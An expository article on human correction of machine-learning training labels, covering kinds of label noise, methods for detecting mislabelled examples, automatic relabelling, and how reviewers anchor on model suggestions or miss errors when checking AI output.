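# Human correction of training data: how it improves robustness, and what errors by the corrector do to the result

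## The correction loop and what robustness means

Human correction of training data is a way to improve a machine-learning model by changing the examples it learns from. A person who judges a label, output or action to be wrong supplies a better one, and the model then trains on the changed data. Radiologists do this for chest X-rays, crowdworkers for social media comments, and robot operators by taking over the controls.

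Most models that people correct in this way learn from labelled examples. An algorithm receives many inputs, each labelled with the right answer, and adjusts the model until its predictions fit the labels. A wrong label therefore trains the model to repeat the mistake. In *A Comprehensive Introduction to Label Noise*, Frénay and Kabán (2014) attribute wrong labels to insufficient information, expert mistakes, subjective judgement and encoding errors. They cite estimates that encoding errors affect around five percent of the entries in real-world databases. Wrong labels lower accuracy, and a model may need more training examples to reach the same accuracy. They also change the apparent frequency of each class, which is serious in medicine if someone uses the labels to estimate how common a disease is.

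The person who corrects the labels can also be wrong, and much of the research on correction deals with the consequences.

### Once round the loop

Suppose a forum's owner trains a classifier to mark comments as offensive or not, using 10,000 old comments that crowdworkers labelled in a hurry. If 1,000 of those labels are wrong, the label noise rate, meaning the share of training labels that are wrong before correction, is 10%.

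The owner trains a model on all 10,000 comments, errors included, and compares its predictions with the stored labels. Most agree, but for some comments the model gives a high probability of "offensive" while the label is "not offensive". These are the suspects, since either the model or the label must be wrong. The owner sends 500 of them to a person, who reads and labels each one, and replaces the stored label wherever the person's label differs. The owner then retrains the model, uses it to pick the next batch of suspects, and repeats the process until the budget runs out.

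Real datasets contain suspect labels. *T5 for Hate Speech, Augmented Data and Ensemble* (2022) lists ten tweets from the HASOC 2021 competition dataset that annotators labelled "not offensive" but that its model classed as offensive, and the paper considers all ten clearly offensive. But the model also disagreed with the label on 160 test tweets marked "not offensive", a third of that class, and the paper attributes this mainly to a training set with too few inoffensive tweets. Disagreement between model and label is therefore a reason to have a person check, since either could be wrong.

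Few projects have the resources to recheck every label, so it matters which ones they choose. One public collection holds 112,000 chest X-rays whose labels a program extracted from written reports, and one review by expert radiologists covered about 4,500 of them. *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues, 2021) gives this example and presents the correction loop as an algorithm. The algorithm ranks examples by how strongly the model's prediction conflicts with the label, and ranks ambiguous ones lower because they need more opinions. It then collects labels for the top example until one answer has a majority, updates the dataset, and fine-tunes the model at intervals.

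The test of the loop used small photographs of ten kinds of object, 5,000 of them for training. A plain classifier reached 73.6% accuracy with clean labels and 64.1% when 30% of the labels were wrong. Relabelling about a third of the images raised accuracy to between 68.4% and 70.9%, depending on which model picked the suspect images, so it recovered roughly half to three quarters of the loss. The relabelling was simulated. Each photograph already had about 51 labels from real annotators, and the program drew its "new" labels from those. The simulated mistakes are therefore realistic in kind, but the set-up leaves out fatigue and anything else that changes between labelling sessions.

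A close variant in medical imaging, *Active Label Refinement for Robust Training of Imbalanced Medical Image Classification Tasks* (2024), first sets aside the labels that look clean, then sends the rest to an expert in batches and retrains the model after each batch. Some methods called label correction involve no person. In *A Confidence-based Acquisition Model for Self-supervised Active Learning and Label Correction* (2023), the model's prediction replaces a suspect label whenever the prediction has higher estimated confidence than the label. This saves annotation effort, but Bernhardt and colleagues warn that a model trained on noisy labels can confirm its own mistakes and add new ones.

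### Active learning and correction

Correction resembles an older technique, active learning, and uses much of the same vocabulary. Active learning usually starts with a small labelled set and a large pool of unlabelled examples. A person labels the examples on which the model's predictions are least certain, and the model is trained again. The aim is to reach good accuracy with few labels.

In correction, a person reviews examples that already have labels, or outputs that the model has produced. In the forum example, active learning would give the person a comment that nobody has labelled yet, while correction would give them one whose label looks wrong. Both can share one labelling budget. *ActiveLab* (2023) describes a method for choosing whether to label a new example or get a second opinion on an old one.

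Active learning aims to improve the model, whereas Bernhardt and colleagues also want correct labels for testing models. In one of their examples, the training and validation labels both had 40% noise. Two models scored 46.5% and 45.9% on the noisy validation labels, but 65.8% and 69.9% on the true labels. Anyone who chose between them using the noisy labels would have deployed the worse one.

Old labels are also worth rechecking because active learning is sensitive to label errors. The examples it selects strongly influence the model's boundary between classes, so a wrong label on one of them does more harm than a wrong label on an average example. Al Forhad and Shi (2026), in *Deep Active Re-Labeling*, compared active learning with random selection under an annotator who errs at a set rate. Active learning did better with perfect labels but worse with moderate noise. They then kept the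 total budget fixed and spent 20% of it on relabelling, with the same error-prone annotator. This visibly improved active learning, even when they chose the examples for relabelling at random, but hardly helped random selection.

### The oracle

The literature calls the source that answers the model's questions the oracle, which is usually a person. The word is unfortunate because it suggests someone who always knows the answer, and the notation often gives the same impression. In *Active Label Refinement*, for example, whatever the expert returns goes straight into the set of clean labels. Bernhardt and colleagues instead use the word for an ideal ranking rule based on full knowledge of how real annotators would answer. Even with this ranking, the labels that come back can be wrong, so they had to add a separate, artificial source that always returns the true label.

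Donmez and Carbonell (2008), in *Proactive learning*, identified four assumptions in active learning: the oracle that answers the learner's questions is always right, always answers, is the only one available, and charges either nothing or the same price for every question. Proactive learning drops all four. An oracle may be wrong, more often on hard questions. It may also refuse to answer because it is unsure or busy, and it may charge more for hard questions. The learner then has to choose which example to ask about and which oracle to ask, within a budget. Later work such as *A POMDP Formulation of Proactive Learning* treats this as a sequence of decisions under uncertainty, but many papers on correction still make the original four assumptions.

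Human error rates depend heavily on the task. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, paid crowdworkers to label 50,000 photographs that already had gold labels (labels that researchers treat as correct when checking others). With ten everyday classes such as cat, ship and truck, about 18% of individual answers were wrong. A majority vote of three people reduced this to 9.03%. With a hundred finer classes and one worker per image, 40.2% of the answers were wrong. The images were tiny and the pay was three cents per ten images plus bonuses, so these figures are a poor guide to how often a radiologist errs.

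Annotators still make mistakes when they are trained and supervised. In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) trained 20 annotators to write messages that would fool a hate-speech detector and to label them correctly. In the first round, a second annotator marked 1,011 of roughly 11,500 entries as incorrect. Experts threw out 385 of these and repaired or relabelled the others where necessary.

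The useful measure is the oracle error rate, which is the share of the oracle's answers that are wrong on the items it is asked about. These items are not a representative sample of the data. Suspect examples are often confusing, so a person who is right about 95% of all comments may do considerably worse on the 500 that the model flags. Whether correction helps depends on whether the answers remove more errors than they add, and on the kinds of errors involved.

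### Kinds of label noise

Researchers sort wrong labels by what the chance of a mistake depends on.

| Kind of noise | The chance of a wrong label depends on | In the forum example |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform (symmetric) | nothing; every example runs the same risk | a worker clicks the wrong button now and then |
| Class-dependent (asymmetric) | the true class | workers miss offensive comments more often than they condemn harmless ones |
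| Example-dependent (instance-dependent) | the true class and the content of the example | workers misread sarcasm, or a dialect they do not speak |
| Annotator-specific | who gives the label, often together with the content | one worker marks every swearword as offensive and another marks none |

Frénay and Kabán use other names, taken from statistics. They call uniform noise "completely at random", example-dependent noise "not at random" and, confusingly, class-dependent noise "at random".

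A noise transition matrix describes labeling errors as a table whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is the probability that an example of true class *i* receives the label *j*. Under uniform noise with *K* classes and noise rate ε, each diagonal entry is 1 − ε and every other entry is ε/(*K* − 1). Class-dependent noise allows any table, as long as the same one applies to all examples. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) points out that neither type accounts for the properties of the individual example. Example-dependent noise needs a separate table for every example.

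Uniform label noise is easy to simulate, but it is the mildest kind. The wrong labels are spread across all the other classes, so with many examples the correct class is still the most common. *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging* (2025) cites work by Oyen and colleagues in which models that tolerate uniform noise lost up to about 20% of their test accuracy when 20% of the labels were wrong and the errors depended on the class.

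People tend to confuse particular classes with each other. When Wei and colleagues had people label photographs, trucks and automobiles swapped labels about 25–30% of the time. Uniform noise, even at a total rate of 40%, would move less than 5% of a class's labels to any one wrong class. Their statistical tests showed that the mistakes also depended on the particular image, and the training methods they compared did worse on human noise than on synthetic noise. An experiment with artificial, uniform errors is therefore likely to overstate how well a method handles human mistakes.

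The stakes are higher when the labels mark offensive language. Sap et al. (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that several widely used datasets associated features of African American English with toxicity. Models trained on these datasets were up to two times more likely to label tweets in that dialect as offensive. Annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when they were told its dialect, so at least some of the bias came from the labelling. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a similar result by Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, who trained classifiers on five separately annotated sets of tweets and found the same bias in all five. This error is systematic, meaning that it recurs on the same kind of example, so adding labels from similar people will not average it out. Adding labels does average out random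 errors, which are independent of the content and of other people's mistakes.

With annotator-specific noise, label errors also depend on who does the labeling. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people to rate the same 15 posts. The higher people scored on a scale of racist beliefs, the less offensive they found anti-Black posts (a correlation of −0.51). In principle, one could estimate a separate table for each annotator and each example. In *Transferring Annotator- and Instance-dependent Transition Matrix for Learning from Crowds*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2023) calculate that with two classes and three labels for each of the 10,000 forum comments, these tables would have 120,000 entries to estimate from 30,000 labels. To make estimation feasible, they assume that similar annotators make similar mistakes.

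All of this assumes that each example has a true label, which the observed label can differ from. For offensive comments, the true label is partly a convention. *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (2021) re-annotated three datasets of toxic text and found that the same text can deserve different labels in different contexts. Allowing several labels per text did not guarantee that annotators agreed more.

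### Three meanings of robustness

Papers on correction commonly promise a more robust model, and they mean at least three things by it.

One kind of robustness is tolerance of wrong training labels, where the model still learns the right rule from a partly wrong dataset. A better learning algorithm can provide this without any correction. In the photograph experiment, a classifier that had first trained on images without labels dropped only from 80.7% to 78.7% when 30% of the labels were wrong. Relabelling instead removes the errors, and it brought that classifier back to 80.3%. The plain classifier had much more to gain from relabelling because it tolerated noise badly.

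Robustness can also mean that a model holds up when its inputs differ from the training data, a difference called distribution shift. Vidgen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which detectors trained on Twitter posts missed hateful posts on Gab, another social network. They found a subtler shift in their own data. Their model did well when the test and training entries came from the same annotators, but its performance dropped substantially when the test entries came from annotators whose work was not in the training data. Even perfect labels on the old data help little here, because it lacks examples from the new setting. It helps more to label inputs from that setting or, for a robot, to have a person take over in the situations the robot gets itself into.

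The third meaning of robustness is that the model avoids failures that are rare or that someone provokes on purpose. A forum troll who learns that the filter catches swearwords will write insults without them. To correct such failures, people search for them and add them to the training data with the right label. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) asked crowdworkers to write offensive messages that a classifier marked as safe, retrained it on them, and repeated this for three rounds of 1,000 messages each. They measured F1 on the offensive class, which ranges from 0 to 100 and is high only if the model catches most offensive messages and raises few false alarms. On test messages from these attacks, F1 rose from 0 to 67.6. The original model scored 0 because only messages that had fooled it counted. As a fairer comparison, a model trained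 on the same number of offensive messages from workers who were not trying to fool a classifier scored 41.8.

The corrected model had become much more robust in one sense, but its score on the original test set of ordinary Wikipedia comments fell from 83.3 to 78.0. The owner of a quiet forum with few trolls might reasonably have kept the old model.

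## Finding the examples that need correction

The forum owner can pay for 500 reviews, and 1,000 of the 10,000 labels are wrong. A random batch of 500 comments would include about 50 wrong labels, while a batch chosen by a detector with 80% flag precision would include 400. Flag precision is the share of examples sent for correction whose labels are wrong. It matters even more when the reviewer makes mistakes, because they could replace any correct label in the batch with a wrong one.

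Nearly all detectors measure how much the model disagrees with the stored labels. The main methods existed by 2023, and tests from 2025 and 2026 mostly add evidence about where they fail.

### Ranking by loss

The simplest detector uses the training loss, the quantity that training is designed to reduce. For a classifier, it is usually −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigns to the stored label. Suppose two comments are labeled "not offensive". If the model assigns that label a probability of 0.9 for one comment and 0.05 for the other, their losses are about 0.1 and 3.0. The owner sends the 500 comments with the highest losses to the reviewer.

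This works only until the model memorises the wrong labels. A large neural network can memorise a whole dataset even if the labels are random, and the loss is then close to zero for right and wrong labels alike. But memorising usually comes late in training. *ChronoSelect* (2025) credits Arpit and colleagues with showing that networks first learn simple patterns shared by many examples, and only later fit the labels that contradict those patterns. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) found that early in training, a network predicts the true class for many mislabelled examples. It also proved that simple linear models go through the same two stages.

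So the owner should stop training early and read the losses then, but it is hard to know when. In one training run in *Learning to Combat Noisy Labels via Classification Margins* (2021), the network learned mainly from the clean examples for 20 epochs (passes through the data). Test accuracy then stopped improving, and after epoch 40 it fell as the network memorised the wrong labels. A scheduled cut in the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) made the memorising much worse. Kim, in *Active Label Correction Using Robust Parameter Update and Entropy Propagation*, also found the right moment hard to pick, because the model at first cannot predict even the clean examples and later overfits. Kim instead weights every example in training and gradually lowers the weight of those whose loss stays high, so the result does not depend on a single epoch. On average, 97.9% of the examples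 flagged this way had wrong labels, against about 91.1% with the loss-based ranking of Bernhardt and colleagues.

Human mistakes make the timing harder still. Wei and colleagues found that networks memorised human errors more easily than synthetic ones at the same noise rate, which they attributed to people making mistakes on misleading or ambiguous images. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), small networks learning modular arithmetic fitted the wrong labels faster than the clean ones from the first epochs, when every update used the whole dataset. The order was similar with handwritten digits. Most networks train on small batches, so the result probably does not rule out loss ranking in practice, but it means the order depends on how the network trains.

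### Averaging over the whole of training

Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, average over many epochs. They use logits, the raw scores that a network gives to each class before it turns them into probabilities. The margin of an example at epoch *t* is

*M*ₜ = (logit of the stored label) − (highest logit of any other class),

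and the area under the margin, or AUM, is the average over all *n* epochs:

AUM = (*M*₁ + *M*₂ + … + *M*ₙ) / *n*.

Their example is a photograph of a bird with the label "dog". Training on the photograph itself raises the "dog" logit, while training on all the correctly labelled birds raises the "bird" logit. For most of training the other birds win, and the margin is negative. With invented numbers for three photographs that all carry the label "dog", it might look like this:

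| Photograph | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | AUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden retriever | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.0 |
| Dog of a rare breed | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Bird | −2 | −4 | −2 | 2 | −1.5 |

At epoch 2 the bird might have a "dog" logit of 1 and a "bird" logit of 5, which gives a margin of −4. By epoch 4 the network has memorised the wrong label and the bird's margin equals the rare dog's, but their average margins across epochs still differ.

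Zero is a poor cut-off, however. On photographs of a hundred classes with 40% label noise, up to 40% of the correctly labelled examples had a negative AUM. Pleiss and colleagues therefore add an extra class and move some random training examples into it (one in eleven if there are ten real classes). The network can fit these only by memorising them, so their AUMs indicate what values to expect from mislabelled examples in that dataset. Any other example is treated as mislabelled if its AUM is at or below the 99th percentile of this group. They stop training before the learning rate is first lowered, then repeat the procedure with a different group in the extra class to cover every example.

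With high rates of uniform noise, the method found at least 90% of the wrong labels, and at least 90% of the labels it flagged were wrong. It did less well on datasets with many classes and little noise. The flagged examples were then deleted rather than corrected. On ten-class photographs with 40% noise, this reduced the test error from 43.3% to 12.5%, compared with 9.7% for a network trained only on the correct labels. These figures are close to best-case because the noise was uniform.

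*Dataset Cartography* (2020) also follows each example through training, but records the probability the model gives the stored label. It plots the mean of this probability against its standard deviation. Examples with a high mean and little variation are easy to learn. Examples whose probability varies widely are ambiguous, and the paper found them useful for reaching high performance. Examples with a low mean and little variation are hard to learn and are often data errors, which makes them a good place for a reviewer to start.

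### Counting the errors in each class

A model can also be more confident about some classes than others, which distorts a single ranking. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) deals with this by setting a threshold for each class, equal to the average predicted probability of that class among the examples that carry its label. These probabilities are out-of-sample, meaning that the predictions for each part of the data come from a model trained on the other parts, so that no model is used to check a label it has memorised.

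Suppose the forum has 2,000 comments labelled "offensive" and 8,000 labelled "not offensive", with thresholds of 0.70 and 0.90. A comment labelled "not offensive" whose probability of being offensive is 0.75 passes the 0.70 threshold, so it counts as a probable error. A comment labelled "offensive" whose probability of being harmless is also 0.75 does not reach 0.90. Its probability of being offensive is only 0.25, so it passes neither threshold and drops out of the count. If an example passes several thresholds, the class with the highest probability wins. The count might come out as follows:

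| Given label | Probably offensive | Probably not offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive | 1,350 | 150 |
| Not offensive | 600 | 5,400 |

The 150 and the 600 are the comments that may be mislabelled. Scaling each row up to its full number of comments gives an estimate that workers labelled about 200 of 7,400 harmless comments "offensive" and about 800 of 2,600 offensive comments "not offensive". This is more useful than a list of suspect comments, because the owner can see that the instructions to workers need fixing. In ImageNet, a large photograph collection, Northcutt and colleagues estimated that 645 images of missiles carried the label of the broader class "projectile". They also found two separate classes for the same kind of swimsuit. Relabelling one image at a time will not fix these problems, because the list of classes needs correcting.

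The method provably finds the label errors exactly if the noise is class-dependent and the probabilities are good enough, but this guarantee does not apply to human mistakes.

### Choosing the correction that helps most

All of these methods look for the labels most likely to be wrong. But a wrong label may have no effect on the model, and correcting it wastes a review. Active label correction, as Kim defines it, looks for the examples whose correction would improve the model most, although most of its algorithms still rank examples by loss or uncertainty.

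Dolatshah, Teoh and colleagues, in *Cleaning Crowdsourced Labels Using Oracles For Supervised Learning*, estimate the benefit directly. Their system, TARS, scores each example by

expected improvement = P(label is wrong) × (performance after correcting it − performance now).

In one of their illustrations, an example with a 0.40 chance of a wrong label lies far from the boundary that the model draws between the classes, and correcting it would not move the boundary. Another has a chance of 0.39, but its correction would shift the boundary considerably. Adding invented gains in accuracy, and a third comment near the boundary whose label is almost certainly right, shows how the rankings differ:

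| Comment | Chance that the label is wrong | Gain if it is wrong | Expected gain | Rank by chance of error | Rank by benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, far from the boundary | 0.40 | 0 points | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| B, its correction moves the boundary | 0.39 | 2 points | 0.78 | 2 | 1 |
| C, on the boundary | 0.01 | 5 points | 0.05 | 3 | 2 |

Ordinary active learning would pick C, because the model is least certain there, and 99 times out of 100 the reviewer would only confirm the label.

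TARS trains a new model for every candidate, so a single round on the forum would take up to 10,000 training runs. The plain version also performed poorly. In some tests it made a good model much worse, even though the simulated oracle never gave a wrong answer. Dolatshah and colleagues fixed this by measuring performance on separate data and favouring examples on which the model was uncertain. With both changes, 100 corrections on an artificial dataset of 1,000 points raised accuracy from 0.77 to 0.94. TARS also beat ranking examples by their chance of error on all four datasets in that comparison. However, none of the four had more than 1,000 examples, the errors were simulated, and the system was given the noise rates in advance. The work is a good argument for considering how much each correction would improve the model, but weak evidence that anyone can calculate this for a large network.

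Kim's algorithm uses less computation to avoid labelling near-duplicates. Uncertain examples tend to be similar to each other, so a batch of the most uncertain comments may contain ten versions of the same insult, when one label would have been enough. After each pick, the algorithm sets that example's uncertainty to zero and lowers the uncertainty of similar examples, so that the next pick is different.

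### Using the reviewer's answers

Detection improves if the reviewer's answers go back into the detector. Nallapati, Surdeanu and Manning tested this early on with a real person in *CorrActive Learning*. They had 7,042 short entries from court records, which non-experts had labelled according to whether a judge had ruled on the meaning of a patent claim. In each round, a simple classifier (logistic regression) picked the four entries it misclassified most badly, a legal expert checked them, and the model trained again. After about 40 rounds, the expert had seen about 160 entries and changed the labels of about 100, or roughly 60% of those shown. F1 rose steadily from about 85. The test used only one expert in one sitting, and the researchers call the result preliminary.

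They then added random errors to the corrected data and used the stored labels to simulate a perfect reviewer. With 20% noise, about 1,000 of some 5,000 training labels were wrong. The system flagged about 820 labels for review before it had no more to flag, and around 80% of those were wrong. It found roughly 650 of the wrong labels and left about a third in place. Even so, the classifier's performance improved by 9.7%. The advantage over random selection appeared mainly when fewer than 25% of the labels were wrong. At higher rates, the model overfitted to the errors and found fewer of them.

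In the first few rounds, random selection produced a better classifier than the detector did, although the detector found more wrong labels. Nallapati and colleagues suspected that the detector began with obvious errors far from the boundary, like comment A in the table above. They suggested starting with random selection and switching to the detector later, but did not test this.

*ActiveAED* (Weber and Plank, 2023) puts the same loop around a version of the AUM. The system flags 50 examples, receives corrected labels, retrains and flags 50 more. Weber and Plank tested it on eight language datasets and measured average precision, which reaches 100 only if every wrong label ranks above every right one. ActiveAED beat the best existing detector on seven of the eight datasets, by 0.6 to 6 points.

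The reviewer's answers account for only part of this gain. ActiveAED also combines several models trained on different parts of the data, and Weber and Plank ran it without the feedback to separate the two effects. On SST, a set of film-review sentences, ActiveAED gained 5.9 points over the best existing detector, but feedback contributed only 0.1. On a set of flight queries, feedback added 6.3 points. Feedback helped mainly after the system had found about 40% of the errors, which makes sense because the first batch is the same with or without it. The reviewer was again simulated and always right. A real reviewer's wrong answers would also go back into the detector.

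### Hard examples, rare groups and learned mistakes

Detectors flag difficult examples as well as wrong labels. In the AUM table, the dog of a rare breed scored much lower than the golden retriever, although both labels were right. Suppose 50 of the forum's comments are in Welsh. With so few examples to learn from, the model will have high losses even on correct Welsh labels, and the reviewer may use a tenth of the budget confirming them. If the owner deletes suspects to save money, the forum could lose all its Welsh training data. Real errors in a small group are also harder to spot, because there are few similar examples with correct labels to keep the model from learning the error. Weber and Plank warn against deleting flagged examples from test data because this removes hard examples along with the errors and makes the model look better than it is.

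Systematic errors, such as the dialect bias in hate-speech labels, never reach the reviewer. A model that has learned the bias gives the wrong labels a high probability, so their loss is low and their margin is large. Correctly labeled harmless comments in that dialect look like the errors instead. Splitting the data does not help, since every part contains the same mistake.

In *Can Active Label Correction Improve LLM-based Modular AI Systems?*, Taneja and Goel (2024) measured how much such errors reduce a classifier's accuracy. They had GPT-3.5, a language model, sort airline queries into 17 intents, and it got about 30% of them wrong. They then made other versions of the data with the same number of errors, produced in different ways, and trained a classifier on each version. Accuracy was 98.2% with correct labels, 97.2% with random errors, 93.5% when the errors depended on the class,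 88.6% when they depended on the query, and 84.0% with GPT-3.5's own errors. They suggest that GPT-3.5's errors are hard for a classifier to ignore or a detector to find because they are plausible. None of these errors came from people, though human errors on photographs behaved similarly.

Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) ran the best recent test with real errors and real reviewers in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*. They rechecked the pedestrian labels in KITTI, a dataset of street scenes for research on self-driving cars. To build a reference, crowdworkers searched 1,497 images for people, then answered short questions about each person they found, with an average of about 48 answers for each. Even on a strict count, the original labels missed or misplaced at least 18% of the pedestrians.

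Penquitt and colleagues then compared existing detectors with this reference. In one setting, there were 330 missing or badly placed pedestrians to find. The candidates from one object-detection model included 186 of them, and those from another included 260, so up to 44% never reached a reviewer. With looser criteria that admit smaller figures, the share rose to 66%. This happens mainly because reviewers see only the boxes that the model proposes, and it proposes none where it fails to recognise a person. Better ranking of the proposals cannot solve this, and only one of the error-detection methods consistently beat the underlying model's own confidence scores. The detectors did save time, finding 150 to 200 errors for no more than the cost of the cheapest human search. The quality of the review also mattered. When workers answered only the question "Is this a pedestrian?", the corrections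 introduced more errors than they removed, even with 11 answers per box.

### Repair without a reviewer

If a model can find suspect labels, it might also repair them. Relabeler, which Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Data-Centric Framework for Detecting and Correcting Corrupted Labels*, introduced, does both without a person. It first compares each label with those of the most similar examples and sets aside the ones that disagree with the majority. It trains a model on the remaining data, moves a suspect back if the model agrees with its label, and repeats this until no more suspects move. For those that remain, it chooses the class *y* that maximises

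P(*y* given the example) × P(stored label given the example and *y*).

The second factor represents which classes are typically confused in the dataset. If people often label trucks as cars, a stored label of "car" is some evidence that the example is a truck.

Nguyen and colleagues added artificial errors that depended on the content of each example. With 20% of the labels wrong at the start, the results were:

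| Dataset | Labels still wrong after repair | Share of changes that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Clickbait (text, 2 classes) | 1.7% | 96% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 4.0% | 85% |
| Agnews (text, 4 classes) | 6.8% | 77% |
| CodeXGLUE (program code, 2 classes) | 19.9% | 33% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 20.3% | 38% |

On three datasets, Relabeler removed most of the errors without human annotation. On the other two, it changed many labels but left about as many wrong as before. The older automatic method in the comparison did worse, raising the share of wrong labels on CIFAR-100 from 20% to over 32%. So automatic repair works when the model can already do the task well. A dataset owner who has no labels known to be correct cannot easily tell which case applies, and would at least need a person to check a sample of the changes.

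Taneja and Goel combine both approaches. In each round, a model changes the labels that strongly conflict with its predictions, a reviewer checks the most suspicious of the rest, and some that still look wrong are left out of training. Only the reviewer's answers carry over to the next round, so the model can undo its own bad changes. On three language tasks, this method matched the performance of training on fully correct labels with 17–24% fewer reviews than even a perfect detector would need, which is one for every wrong label.

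## Relabelling and rewriting: how a correction is made and trained on

Once a detector has picked 500 suspect comments, the forum owner has to decide what the reviewer will see and do. The reviewer could label each comment afresh, without the old label, or could see that label and accept or reject it. Suppose the forum also has a language model that drafts replies to members. For these drafts, the reviewer could rank several of them, edit one, or fix the first wrong token in one and let the model write the rest. (A token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which a language model writes.)

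| Task | Cost per item | Training signal | Likely mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label afresh | A full reading and a decision | An independent label | Slips, and labels the person does not think of |
| Accept or reject a label | One click, plus the right answer if the owner asks for it | A confirmed label, or only the news that the label is wrong | Accepting plausible errors |
| Rank outputs | Reading all of them | Which output is better, but not where or why | Arbitrary choices between outputs with different flaws |
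| Edit a finished text | Reading, typing and rereading | A corrected text and the original to compare it with | Missing repeats of an error, or rewriting to personal taste |
| Fix the first wrong token and continue | Reading, and a click or a few typed words per error | A corrected text and the exact place of each fix | Stopping too early or too late, or picking a poor token from the model's list |

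In most of these tasks the person sees an answer before giving one, and that affects what they decide.

### Anchoring on a suggested answer

People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured this in an experiment with 410 crowdworkers. The main part used 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and vaccination, with 20 possible labels for the themes people raised. Five workers labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

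Workers who saw no suggestions chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4, a language model, had picked. Workers who saw GPT-4's labels chose 81% to 87% of them, and telling them that the suggestions came from an AI made little difference. The suggestions saved no time. Workers took 54 seconds per excerpt without them and 66 to 79 seconds with them, although the longer times include answering a short extra question about how useful the suggestions were. The suggestions made workers more confident in their answers.

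These labels are a matter of interpretation, so workers who moved towards GPT-4's suggestions were not necessarily wrong. The suggestions may have reminded them of labels they would otherwise have missed. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which labels what a text reveals about its speaker, found such omissions in routine human work. For eight of nine labels, annotators were right over 90% of the time when they applied the label, but they often missed about half of the cases where it applied. That check covered only texts on which people and models disagreed, so it probably overstates the omissions.

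Anchoring does more obvious damage when the labels are used to test a model. GPT-4 had an average F1 of 47 out of 100 against labels from unaided workers, and 79 against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions. The score rose because the test labels now included GPT-4's own answers, not because the model had improved. Conclusions drawn from the data changed too. The label for people who based their vaccine decision on data was applied to 4 excerpts without suggestions and 19 with them.

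Experts also anchor on a model's suggestions. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators' chance-corrected agreement with a language model averaged 43.9% when they worked alone and 71.5% when they saw its suggestions. *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains* (2019) found that annotators in one of its two fields kept leaning towards the model's labels after the suggestions stopped, while in the other field the bias faded.

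Whether anchoring lowers quality depends on how good the suggestions are and how easily people can spot the bad ones. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016) found that people who corrected a program's grammatical analyses produced worse annotations than people who corrected a human's. But a 1993 comparison found that correcting a program's part-of-speech tags gave better results than tagging from scratch. *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) is also more reassuring, since its student annotators overruled many wrong suggestions, including 99 cases where they changed "comment" to "unrelated". However, a count of corrected errors does not show how many the students missed.

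Anchored mistakes also tend to be systematic. Fort and Sagot found in 2010 that errors were more often systematic when people reviewed a program's labels than when they worked without them. If five reviewers see the same wrong suggestion, several may accept it, so high agreement among them is weak evidence that they are right.

The screens in recent tools are designed to limit the effect. *WhoSaidIt* reveals the model's labels only after the annotator's first judgement. *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026), a system for evaluating AI applications, shows an AI's label but makes reviewers choose one themselves instead of clicking "approve". *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), designed for historical documents, shows people two conflicting outputs so that no single answer becomes the anchor. Hiding the label at first is the safest of these designs because it preserves an independent answer, but it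 requires a full judgement on every item.

### Accepting or rejecting an answer

Researchers need a task with known answers to measure how many errors reviewers miss. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Participants saw each figure attributed to an AI, but the researchers had chosen the figures and planted the errors. They scored each person on seven figures, four of which were wrong.

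Reviewers caught 82% of typos, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell of the table. When spotting an error required understanding the reporting rules, they caught only 31%. A majority vote among reviewers would not help with these errors, because if three people each have an independent 31% chance of catching one, a majority of them will catch it only 23% of the time.

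Half of the participants had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer figures, so they missed more errors but wrongly rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, though this difference disappeared after adjustment for personal characteristics and time spent. The result depends on how many figures are wrong, and in a batch where 80% of the labels are wrong, the extra missed errors would matter more than the few correct labels saved. But a rejection without a typed answer gives the model no new target to train on unless there are only two classes.

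A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect, but participants who were sceptical of AI missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall. Because everyone saw suggested figures, the experiment cannot show how well the same people would have done without them.

### Ranking and editing text

A wrong sentence can have many more possible corrections than a wrong class label. Instead of writing a correction, a person can rank several outputs by giving preference labels, which are judgements of which of two outputs is better. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) point out in *RLHF-V* that, with long texts, annotators often cannot agree on a ranking when each output has its own flaws, and even a clear ranking does not supply the right answer if every output is wrong.

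Editing supplies an answer, but only some texts are worth editing. In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 14,461 edited responses for NVIDIA. One group of annotators wrote feedback on language models' responses, and another edited the responses to follow it. The researchers left out responses that most annotators found perfectly helpful, because there was nothing to improve, and those that most found not helpful, because they would need a complete rewrite.

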